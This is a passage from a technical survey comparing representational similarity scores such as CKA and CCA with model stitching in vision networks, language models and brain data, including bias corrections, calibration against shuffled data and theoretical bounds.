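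*Model Alignment Search* (2025) applied both kinds of measure to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, with different seeds. Its similarity score was RSA, a close relative of CKA from neuroscience. RSA could be low for the networks' embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols, but behaviour still carried over well after a learned alignment transferred activations from one network to the other.

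### Layers that are better as well as different

Stitching can show that one network's layers are better than another's. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then stitched the early layers of each into the 10,000-image network. When the early layers came from the 25,000-image network, the stitched network made fewer errors than the intact 10,000-image network, so the stitching penalty was negative. The amount of training data made little difference to the first few layers but a large difference to the middle ones.

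CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell to about 0 at some layers. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the two networks had learned unrelated things. The stitching experiment described in the main text doesn't use exactly the same pair, because its receiver is the 10,000-image network. However, Bansal and colleagues describe the better layers as compatible with the 5,000-image network too.

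They also predicted from the stitching results that, if some layers need little data, they could train those layers on a small sample, freeze them, and train only the others on the full dataset. They trained the first three and last three layers, about half of the network's layers, on 5,000 images and the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within about 2 points of the original's. CKA between the small-sample and large-sample networks could have suggested which layers change most with more data, but not that the changed layers would still fit.

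An experiment on width compared ResNet-18s with a quarter, one and two times the normal number of channels. Replacing a narrower network's early layers with those of a wider one improved it, but the reverse swap did not improve the wider network. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was between 0.7 and 0.9. Few people would call those layers very different, so the disagreement here is mostly that stitching helped in only one direction.

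Stitching and CKA disagreed less about training time. Layers from a network after 160 passes through the data improved the same network as it stood after 80 passes, and CKA between the two stages was high. The layers were therefore similar by both measures, but only stitching showed that the later ones were better. The paper's summary table groups data, time and width together and describes all three as "far" apart by CKA, which is misleading for training time.

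### Networks that receive different inputs

A harder test is to train two networks on different descriptions of the same images. In *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022) trained some networks on ordinary images and others on persistence images. A persistence image records when connected regions and holes appear, and how long they last, as a brightness threshold is raised step by step. It describes the shapes in the original picture but does not look like it.

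The experiments used handwritten 0s, 1s and 8s, which have different numbers of holes, and photographs of three kinds of texture. For both measures, the conversion to a persistence image counted as the first layer of the network, so both networks in each pair still took the same pictures as input.

CKA was generally much lower between a network trained on ordinary images and one trained on persistence images than between two networks trained on the same kind of input. Stitching accuracy was usually lower too, but by far less, and at some layers there was no gap. In the middle of a convolutional network for digits, early layers trained on persistence images worked as well with late layers trained on ordinary images as with late layers trained on persistence images. At one layer of AlexNet, an older image network, the mixed combination was significantly more accurate on the textures than two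 persistence-image networks stitched together.

In the last result, the persistence-image sender stitched to an ordinary receiver may have benefited from the receiver's better late layers, because networks trained on ordinary images were more accurate to begin with. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their tasks also had only three classes, and each average covers three or four pairs of networks. Classifying a digit as having no holes, one or two requires very little from a sender. The experiment is still a good example of low CKA with successful stitching, since it includes both measures for every combination and a baseline for each.

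### When the two measures agree

Stitching and CKA also agree in some cases. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained ResNet-18 with random weights to the late layers of a trained one. The stitching penalty was low at the first few layers and high at the deeper ones, and CKA showed the same pattern. By both measures, the early layers of a trained network are fairly similar to random ones.

In the other experiments, therefore, a small penalty at the first layers is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because a network that has learned nothing would also do reasonably well there. A small penalty at a deep layer is much stronger evidence.

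*ReStNet* (2025) joins parts of existing image networks to fit devices with limited computing power. It relies on CKA and stitching agreeing, because it uses CKA to choose where to cut the networks. Across all the datasets and pairs of networks in its experiments, cuts with a higher CKA tended to give a more accurate stitched network. This is compatible with the exceptions above, because CKA can be useful for ranking possible cuts even if its value at the best cut is low, or if some cuts with low scores would also have worked.

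Ordinary networks with different seeds often score high on both measures. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the output of their stitching layers with the receivers' own activations and found an average CKA of 0.92 for ResNets and 0.88 for Tiny-10, a ten-layer convolutional network. These values are not directly comparable with the ones above because they were measured after the stitching layer had adapted the sender's activations to the receiver.

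### What happens to the scores as a stitch improves

Csiszárik and colleagues first tested how well networks with different seeds stitch, using both ways of fitting the stitching layer. They averaged ten runs each for Tiny-10 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and for Inception V1, a larger network trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. With task loss matching, the stitched networks came close to the receiver's accuracy at nearly every layer. The lowest relative accuracy was 80%, at the first convolution of ResNet-20. Direct matching did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

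On the faces, relative accuracy between seeds was at least 99.8% with task loss matching and 98.7% with direct matching. For senders trained on ImageNet and never trained to recognise facial attributes, relative accuracy with task loss matching fell from 99.8% at the earliest layer to 97.0% at the latest.

These percentages overstate how well stitching worked, because always giving the most common answer for each attribute already yields a relative accuracy of 87.6%. At the latest layer, stitching from the ImageNet sender lost about a quarter of the receiver's advantage over this baseline. Stitching between seeds lost less than 2% of it.

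Csiszárik and colleagues next tracked the similarity scores while training a stitching layer at the third layer of Tiny-10, in ten runs. They started from the least-squares solution and trained on the task loss. At each step, they compared the stitching layer's output with the receiver's own activations at the same layer.

CKA fell as the stitched network improved. $R^2$ fell too, but this was inevitable because the least-squares solution already had the highest possible $R^2$. The fall in CKA is more interesting because least squares does not maximise CKA, so it did not have to fall.

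The CCA score could not change, because CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps such as the stitching layer. The SVCCA score fluctuated, because a slight change in the stitching layer can alter which principal components SVCCA keeps. On average, the SVCCA score did not correlate with performance.

This experiment covers only one layer of one small network, and its results varied considerably between runs, but it shows that a representation can become more useful to a receiver while becoming less like the receiver's own. A separate experiment, in which the authors trained a stitching layer to lower CKA, belongs with the other attempts to manipulate the score.

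Part of the explanation may be that the stitch in Tiny-10 came just before a ReLU. If the receiver's own activation is −1 and the stitching layer produces −5, the ReLU turns both into 0. The difference is a large error under direct matching and also affects CKA, but it doesn't change the network's output.

Csiszárik and colleagues tried several ways to focus direct matching on what matters for the receiver's output. Giving more weight to large activations improved accuracy significantly in Tiny-10, as expected if the exact values of low activations matter little. Weighting each activation by how strongly the receiver's output responds to small changes in it brought no consistent gain, although it seems more principled.

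Restricting the stitching layer widened the gap between direct matching and task loss matching. The bottleneck experiment in the previous section showed that the directions with the most variance were not the most useful ones, and it gave similar results in ResNet-20. Another experiment forced most of the stitching layer's weights to zero, so that each receiving channel could draw on only a few of the sender's. With 80% to 90% of the weights at zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply, while task loss matching still found a workable combination. In both experiments, information about the task mattered most when the stitching layer couldn't reproduce everything.

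### Language models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, applied both measures to transformers trained on text. They began with small models of three and four layers, with 9 and 13 million parameters. Some used the GeLU activation function, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which amplifies large activations and shrinks small ones to make individual neurons easier to interpret.

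At every layer, stitching a SoLU sender into a GeLU receiver raised the loss more than stitching in the other direction. The paper suggests that SoLU layers carry less information useful for predicting text. As with the networks of different widths, CKA could not have revealed this difference because it is symmetric.

Some of the asymmetry may come from the training of the stitching layer. GeLU models did worse than SoLU models when stitched to themselves, even though a perfect stitching layer would only have to copy its input. GeLU receivers may therefore be harder to stitch into, whatever the sender. Stitching between the two types was worse than either self-stitch, so the type of model seems to matter, but we can't tell from this how much of the gap between the two directions is due to optimisation.

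The second experiment found close agreement. It used copies of BERT, an older language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on sentences designed to catch a model that merely looks for shared words, some did fairly well and others failed badly.

Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst copies and compared all 190 pairs. They joined the models directly, without a stitching layer, which is possible because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights. Pairs from the same group stitched with almost no loss at any layer. Pairs from different groups also stitched well at earlier layers, but accuracy dropped significantly when the cut came in the last quarter of the network. CKA separated the two groups in the same late layers. Both measures distinguished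 the groups using only ordinary sentences, on which the two groups performed equally well.

The measures agree when there is no stitching layer, possibly because the late layers then receive the sender's features unchanged. A trained stitching layer can rescale, discard or combine features, and this accounts for most of the disagreements above.

The same paper compares models from the Pythia family using CKA alone. The intermediate layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model had unusually low similarity to those of the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, which resembled one another. The paper notes that the 2.8-billion-parameter model's attention heads, which move information between words, are unusually small. It doesn't test stitching between this model and the others, so it isn't clear whether the model's layers are incompatible with theirs or merely have a different geometry.

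In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between CKA and stitching. They joined a version of Pythia, a transformer, with a version of RWKV, a recurrent model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of a transformer's growing record of earlier words. Both language models have about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of the same width, and both divide text into the same tokens. CKA averaged only 0.05 between layers at the same depth, hardly more than the 0.03 between layers at different depths.

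They fitted an affine map to predict one model's activations from the other's, without a task loss, and placed it between the two halves. The table gives accuracy on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Layers taken from the sender | Pythia into RWKV, ARC-Easy | Pythia into RWKV, SciQ | RWKV into Pythia, ARC-Easy | RWKV into Pythia, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
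| 5 | 60.2 | 69.6 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| 9 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| 25 | 59.2 | 68.2 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| None (intact receiver) | 61.8 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 81.0 |

Relative accuracy was between 0.91 and 1.04 with Pythia as the sender, but only between 0.44 and 0.66 with RWKV as the sender. A more powerful non-linear adapter, also trained without the task loss, raised the RWKV-into-Pythia scores to 59.6% and 70.9% at the earliest cut, but they still declined at deeper cuts. The average CKA of 0.05 covers the same pairs of layers in both directions, so it can't explain the difference between directions.

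To test whether Pythia's layers alone could account for the stitched model's scores, Kotama and colleagues connected Pythia's early layers straight to its own output. After five layers, this shortcut scored only 26.8% and 30.5%, so RWKV's later layers must have been essential to the stitched model. After 25 layers, the shortcut did about as well as the model stitched with the adapter, which makes the successful stitch at that depth much less impressive than the one at five layers.

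The CKA may be low partly because of scale. It was computed on the raw activations, so a few dimensions with very large values could have dominated it, as some images did in the ResNets. The affine map was fitted after every dimension had been standardised, and it predicted about half of the variance in the other model's activations on fresh text. That is far more overlap than one would expect from a CKA of 0.05.

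A stitched model can do almost as well as an unstitched one on multiple-choice questions and still be much worse at predicting ordinary prose. Kotama and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On Wikipedia articles, RWKV alone scored 11.3. With Pythia's first five layers in front, it scored 21.7, even after they had refitted the affine map on Wikipedia text. On instruction data similar to what both models had seen in training, perplexity rose much less, from 3.4 to 3.9.

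## Can CKA change while the network's behaviour stays the same?

CKA can change a lot while the network's behaviour stays the same. Csiszárik and colleagues showed this by stitching a trained ResNet, three times the usual width, to itself. The stitching layer began as the identity map, which passes every activation on unchanged, so at first the stitched network was the same as the original and CKA across the stitching layer was 1.

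They then trained the stitching layer to keep solving the task while lowering CKA, which they could add to the loss as a penalty because it is differentiable. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. That is lower than the average of 0.922 (standard deviation 0.098) they found when stitching ResNets with different seeds in the ordinary way, even though here the network was being compared with itself.

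That comparison is loose, because the average covers all layers of ten pairs of networks, while the self-stitch involves one layer of a wide network. But the late layers were frozen, so the same layers did equally well with both versions of the activations. Mean CCA would have stayed at 1 as long as the trained map remained invertible.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that CKA can get arbitrarily close to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function and match perfectly under a linear map. Duplicating features is enough to produce such a pair.

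### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a different change. Take a centred representation $X$ and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset $S$ of the inputs where they are and move all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction $v$. If $S$ contains a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, then as $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

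$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\lVert x\rVert^2\big]}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}, \qquad \dim_{PR}(X)=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The second factor compares the squared length of the subset's mean with the average squared length of all activations. The participation ratio $\dim_{PR}$ is an effective number of dimensions, computed from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the principal components. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and it equals the full width if all components have equal variance.

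As the shift grows, it accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy. CKA then approaches a limit that depends only on how strongly the original layer separated the moved inputs from the others, and not on the direction $v$. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's incoming weights are orthogonal to $v$.

The subset can be a single input. CKA centres the data, so moving all the other inputs one way has the same effect on it as moving that input the other way. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an input of average length, the limit is $\tfrac{1}{9999}\times 1\times 10$, or 0.001. A single distant outlier among 10,000 inputs can therefore reduce CKA from 1 to almost 0.

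Davari and colleagues tested this first on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Distances within each cube stayed the same, and a plane could still separate the two. CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, and its limit, calculated from the formula, is about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel, a common non-linear version, behaved similarly unless the kernel was so narrow that only very close neighbours affected the result.

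They then used the last hidden layer of a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted linear boundaries between the classes and moved one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA fell to about 0, although one linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to move it much further.

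Such a shift would barely change the CCA score. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, every combination of neurons orthogonal to $v$ is unchanged, so at least 999 of the 1,000 canonical correlations are exactly 1. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and mention the Procrustes distance as one that is easy to interpret, but it is no better than CKA for this problem. With the two cubes, the normalised distance approaches 1.37, close to its maximum of 1.41.

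### Choosing the score in advance

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and display the results as a square heat map. Davari and colleagues chose the map they wanted and retrained a network to produce it. The loss had two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\big).$$

The first part keeps the network's outputs close to the original's, and the second pulls the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ towards its target. During training, the weight $\lambda$ went down whenever validation accuracy had dropped too far and up otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network before and after.

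| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA (%) | Accuracy, RBF CKA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers alike | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers different | 85.4 | 84.3 |

Other targets included a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting maps clearly resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. Davari and colleagues also changed the maps of ResNet-34s two, four and five times the normal width to match the map of a normal-width network. This removed the block structure that wide networks tend to have, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

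A CKA score, whether high or low, is therefore equally weak evidence about whether two layers do the same thing. Earlier work had found low CKA between the early and late layers of trained networks, but the retrained networks show that a good network doesn't need this difference, at least as far as CKA can measure it.

Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become alike, and found that some images from a single class had moved far away from everything else. This is the same kind of shift as in the theorem, though the network was not explicitly trained to produce it. Such a shift can also raise CKA when two layers separate the same inputs from the rest.

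Equal accuracy in this experiment doesn't mean equal behaviour, since two networks that are both right 85% of the time can make different mistakes. The distillation loss discourages this, but the published comparison covers only accuracy. The experiment is also limited because retraining changed weights throughout the network, so the layers really were different afterwards. CKA correctly measured a change in geometry, but that change had little effect on accuracy.

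*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models learn different features by penalising high CKA. In language models, CKA between activations fell as intended, but the models' predictions hardly changed. CKA also stayed high between the gradients of the prediction loss, which show how the loss responds to small changes at each layer. In image classifiers, the gradients did become less alike. The paper suggests that language modelling takes up much more of a network's capacity, leaving less room for an alternative solution.

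### Dominant inputs in ordinary networks

One fair objection is that almost any score will fail if someone optimises against it. Davari and colleagues partly agree. They say that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they studied, and that caution matters most when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet. A carrot-shaped heat map is not evidence of how often CKA misleads people in practice.

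The mechanism behind these results also occurs in ordinary networks, as with the blue and white backgrounds in the previous section. In networks with block structure, Nguyen and colleagues projected each image's activations onto the first principal component and found two separate groups. Most images had small values, while a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. Networks without block structure showed only one group.

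Images with unusually large activations have a disproportionate effect on CKA because it compares tables of dot products and squares their entries when it normalises them. If an image's activations are ten times as large as usual, its dot product with itself is 100 times as large, and the square of that is 10,000 times as large.

Even without any manipulation, the dominant images in these networks lower CKA between seeds, as described earlier, and raise it between layers of one network. Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that each layer still applies a non-linear transformation to its input.

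The effect also appeared in a network trained on microscope images of lymph nodes rather than photographs of everyday objects. There, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds. Every CKA kernel that Nguyen and colleagues tried was sensitive to these images, though the linear one produced the strongest blocks. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the block structure.

Some language models have a similar problem with individual neurons. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without them needed hundreds. In all five models examined in *LastOPD* (2026), the most active channel was on average 32 to 83 times as active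 as the median channel.

Researchers have begun to check for this. *LastOPD* includes a second CKA map computed without the largest 1% of channels. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) computes CKA only after removing the five dimensions with the highest variance. It is better to publish CKA both with and without the large components, because the difference shows how much of the score depends on a few inputs or neurons. If the late layers use the large channels, a score computed only without them leaves out information those layers use.

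Davari and colleagues also found unexpectedly high CKA without any manipulation. They compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between the early layers was high, even though their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful when tested with linear probes. This is weaker evidence against CKA than it seems, because different filters may still pass on much the same information. Bansal and colleagues found that an untrained network's first layers also stitch well into a trained network.

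### Too few inputs

CKA can also change while the network stays the same, because it depends on the number of inputs used. Suppose two wide layers are unrelated and their activations are random. If each layer has many more dimensions than there are inputs, the activation vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each has a large dot product with itself and small ones with the others. This is true of both layers, so their tables of dot products look almost the same and CKA approaches 1.

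Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for independent random layers with $P_1$ and $P_2$ neurons and $N$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\big(P_1^2+(N+1)P_1\big)\big(P_2^2+(N+1)P_2\big)}},$$

which becomes $P/(P+N+1)$ if both layers have $P$ neurons. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions than they have neurons, so the effect on them is smaller.

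CCA has a similar problem. The centred activations of $P$ neurons span at most $P$ dimensions of an $(N-1)$-dimensional space, so two unrelated layers overlap by chance, with a mean squared canonical correlation of about $P/(N-1)$. Once both layers have at least $N-1$ neurons and full rank, each can reproduce any centred pattern across the inputs exactly. All $N-1$ correlations are then 1, whether the layers are identical or unrelated. With still more neurons, the mean falls only because the same sum is divided by a larger width. The table shows both scores for unrelated layers of equal width and 1,000 inputs.

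| Neurons in each layer | Linear CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found the same rise and fall of mean CCA in simulations. PWCCA rose towards its maximum and stayed there. SVCCA was largely unaffected by width because it first reduces each layer to a few components.

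Murphy and colleagues show how misleading the bias can be with real data. They compared layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairs than for the shuffled ones with fMRI recordings, and there was no difference with MEG recordings.

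The standard remedy is debiased CKA. It leaves out each input's dot product with itself, which is the source of the inflation, and adjusts for the centring. With $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ as the two uncentred tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, $n$ inputs, and $\mathbf{1}$ as a column of ones, the estimator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right].$$

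Debiased CKA is $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)$. Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be slightly negative. In the brain comparison, it was zero for shuffled data. For correctly paired data, it showed a small positive similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

Debiasing CKA doesn't protect it against dominant inputs. Nguyen and colleagues still found the block structure when they used the debiased estimator, and Davari and colleagues used the same estimator when they retrained networks to match chosen CKA maps.

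### Calibrating against shuffled data

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffling test into a correction that works for any similarity score. They compute the score $s$ for the correctly paired inputs, then shuffle the rows of one representation a few hundred times and recompute it each time. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

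$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, calibration lowers a CKA of 0.6 to 0.2 but leaves perfect similarity at 1. In tests, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, so for a single pair of layers the main advantage of calibration is that it also works for scores that have no debiased version.

The method also corrects for the number of layers compared. Many studies compare all layers of two networks and report only the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to choose from, so their highest score tends to be higher even if nothing matches. Gröger and colleagues repeat this search after every shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

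Calibrating CKA changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. With debiased CKA it fell from 0.65 to about zero, which suggests that picking the best pair of layers had contributed to the trend, as well as width. The correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, for a score based on whether inputs keep the same nearest neighbours. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, so the results cast doubt only on the trend with capability.

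*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the difference between the CKA and nearest-neighbour results may depend partly on taking the maximum over layers. It also proves that CKA can change when all distances are stretched unevenly but keep their order, even though every nearest neighbour stays the same. Representations can therefore share much of their structure even when the trend in calibrated CKA is weak. Calibration can show that a similarity is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the late layers could use it.

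### Too few neurons

Recording only some of a layer's neurons has the opposite effect and makes similar layers look different. This mostly concerns neuroscience, where an experiment captures a tiny fraction of the cells in a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low by a predictable factor:

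$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CKA}}\big]\approx \mathrm{CKA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}.$$

Here $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the full populations. If two populations match perfectly and each has a participation ratio of 300, recording 200 neurons from each gives a CKA of about 0.40.

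Kang and colleagues trace the error to the principal components. In a small sample of neurons, all but the strongest components mix with one another and no longer point in the right directions. This lowers both CKA and a version of CCA restricted to the top ten components. They confirmed the effect in a ResNet-18, where even CKA between a layer and a small random sample of its own neurons was badly misleading.

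Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for limited numbers of both inputs and neurons. It is meant for samples from a larger population, and its scores can differ greatly from those of the debiased estimator. When Gröger and colleagues tested it on simulated layers with some shared signal, its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above the debiased and calibrated scores. The debiased estimator is therefore the better choice for someone who has all of a layer's activations, as is usual with artificial networks.

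## If CKA or CCA calls two layers alike, will they stitch?

Two layers with a high similarity score usually stitch well. An exact match guarantees this, but a CKA of 0.99 doesn't, because the layers may still differ in a feature that the receiving network needs. The literature has few clear examples of this failure in trained networks.

### When two layers match exactly

Almudévar and Ortega describe both stitching and similarity scores in terms of usable information. In ordinary information theory, a layer is informative about a label if some function, however complicated, can predict the label from the layer. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of functions can extract. Suppose a layer has two features, each either 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they are equal. The features determine the label, but a linear classifier does no better than guessing, so the layer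 has no linearly usable information about it.

Write $\mathcal V$ for the family of functions, $Z$ for the layer's activations and $Y$ for the label. The definition compares the lowest average loss that the family can reach with and without the activations:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(\varnothing),y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(z),y)\big].$$

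The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the function gets no activations. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the function gives to the correct label.

To connect this with stitching, let the family consist of the receiver's late layers $T_B$, either on their own or after any permitted stitching layer $S$. The usable information that the receiver's activations $z_B$ add to the sender's activations $z_A$ is then

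$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_B\to Y\mid Z_A)=\max\Big(0,\;\inf_{S}\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(T_B(S(z_A)),y)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ell(T_B(z_B),y)\big]\Big).$$

This is the stitching penalty, measured in cross-entropy instead of error, with negative penalties counted as zero. If the intact receiver has a loss of 0.20 and the best stitched network has a loss of 0.26, the sender lacks 0.06 units of information that the receiver could have used. The equation follows almost directly from the choice of family, so it mostly restates that choice. In this framework, two layers are functionally similar when the quantity is zero in both directions.

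For representational similarity, the functions have to predict the other layer's activations instead of the label. Almudévar and Ortega measure success by the share of variance that they reproduce:

$$S_{\text{rep}}(A\to B)=1-\frac{\inf_{\psi\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\,\lVert z_B-\psi(z_A)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z_B)}.$$

With affine functions, this is the $R^2$ of direct matching. The final reconstruction score is the lower of the two directions.

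The guarantee applies when the reconstruction score is perfect, meaning that some map $\psi$ in the permitted family turns the sender's activations into exactly the receiver's: $z_B=\psi(z_A)$ for every input. With $\psi$ as the stitching layer, the receiver's late layers get their usual activations and give the same outputs, so the loss doesn't change. The best stitching layer can't do worse than $\psi$, so the quantity above is zero. The same argument with the inverse map covers the other direction. The proof doesn't depend on the label, so the guarantee holds for every task that the input determines.

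The converse fails, as the thousand noise features showed, so Almudévar and Ortega describe representational similarity as sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary.

The guarantee requires each layer to be a deterministic function of the input and the family to be closed under composition, which means that applying one permitted map after another gives a permitted map. Affine maps are closed in this sense. The more demanding conditions are that the match is lossless and that the experimenter's stitching layer can represent both $\psi$ and its inverse.

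A CKA of exactly 1 can meet these conditions. The two tables of dot products are then proportional, so the layers differ only by a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling, apart from any redundant dimensions. An unrestricted linear stitching layer can undo these differences. A 1×1 convolution may not, because it can't restore shuffled positions.

If the mean CCA is exactly 1, measured on enough inputs to rule out chance, a linear map can produce the narrower layer from the wider one. If the widths differ, the reverse map may not exist, so stitching is only certain to work from the wider layer to the narrower one.

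### How much can a score of 0.99 hide?

Two real layers hardly ever match exactly, and a score slightly below 1 doesn't rule out much. Some arithmetic with uncorrelated features shows that CKA can stay high even when large features are lost, not just the tiny label feature from the earlier example.

Suppose the receiver's layer has 100 features of equal variance and the sender's layer has 90 of them. CKA is $\sqrt{90/100}$, or about 0.95. If the task depends on the ten missing features, no stitching layer can recover them, and the stitched network can do no better than chance.

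A dominant feature can hide even more. Let both layers share one feature of variance 100, and give each layer 50 features of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+50}\approx 0.995.$$

The 50 private features hold a third of each layer's variance. If the late layers of both networks rely on them and ignore the dominant feature, stitching fails in both directions. This example is the reverse of the earlier one, in which two layers shared 50 features but had different dominant ones, and CKA was close to zero.

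| Receiver's layer and sender's layer | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Receiver's variance that the sender can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal features; 99 of them | 0.995 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 equal features; 90 of them | 0.95 | 1 | 90% |
| One large shared feature and 50 private ones in each | 0.995 | 0.02 | 67% |

Mean CCA gives a clear warning in the last row but none in the other two. The share of reproduced variance is more informative than CKA in the last row, but it can't show whether the missing variance matters for the task.

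Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, derive a bound that covers imperfect matches. They assume a linear stitching layer, a loss equal to the squared error of the output, and late layers with a limited sensitivity $\kappa$. Moving the activations by some distance must never move the output by more than $\kappa$ times that distance. Write $R_B$ for the intact receiver's loss and $\tilde A$ for the squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of the receiver's activations from the sender's. Their bound is equivalent to

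$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_B}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}.$$

The proof uses the least-squares map as the stitching layer. Its output differs from the receiver's activations by a root mean square of $\sqrt{\tilde A}$, so the late layers' output changes by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}$ in root mean square. This change adds to the receiver's existing error. A stitching layer trained on the task can do no worse.

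For the small label feature, the bound can be exact. If the late layers amplify the feature tenfold, from ±0.1 to the correct answer, ±1, then $\kappa=10$, $\tilde A=0.01$ and $R_B=0$, so the bound on the loss is 1. The best a stitched network can do without the feature is answer 0 every time, which also gives a loss of 1.

Insulla and colleagues present this as a bound by kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, and conclude that alignment implies stitchability but not the reverse. However, the quantity in the bound differs from CKA because it depends on the absolute amount of the receiver's variance that is missing. In the last row of the table, $\tilde A$ is 50 even though CKA is 0.995. The bound can also be very loose for deep networks, since the sensitivity of several layers together can be as large as the product of their individual sensitivities, and it doesn't directly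 cover classification error, which most stitching experiments report.

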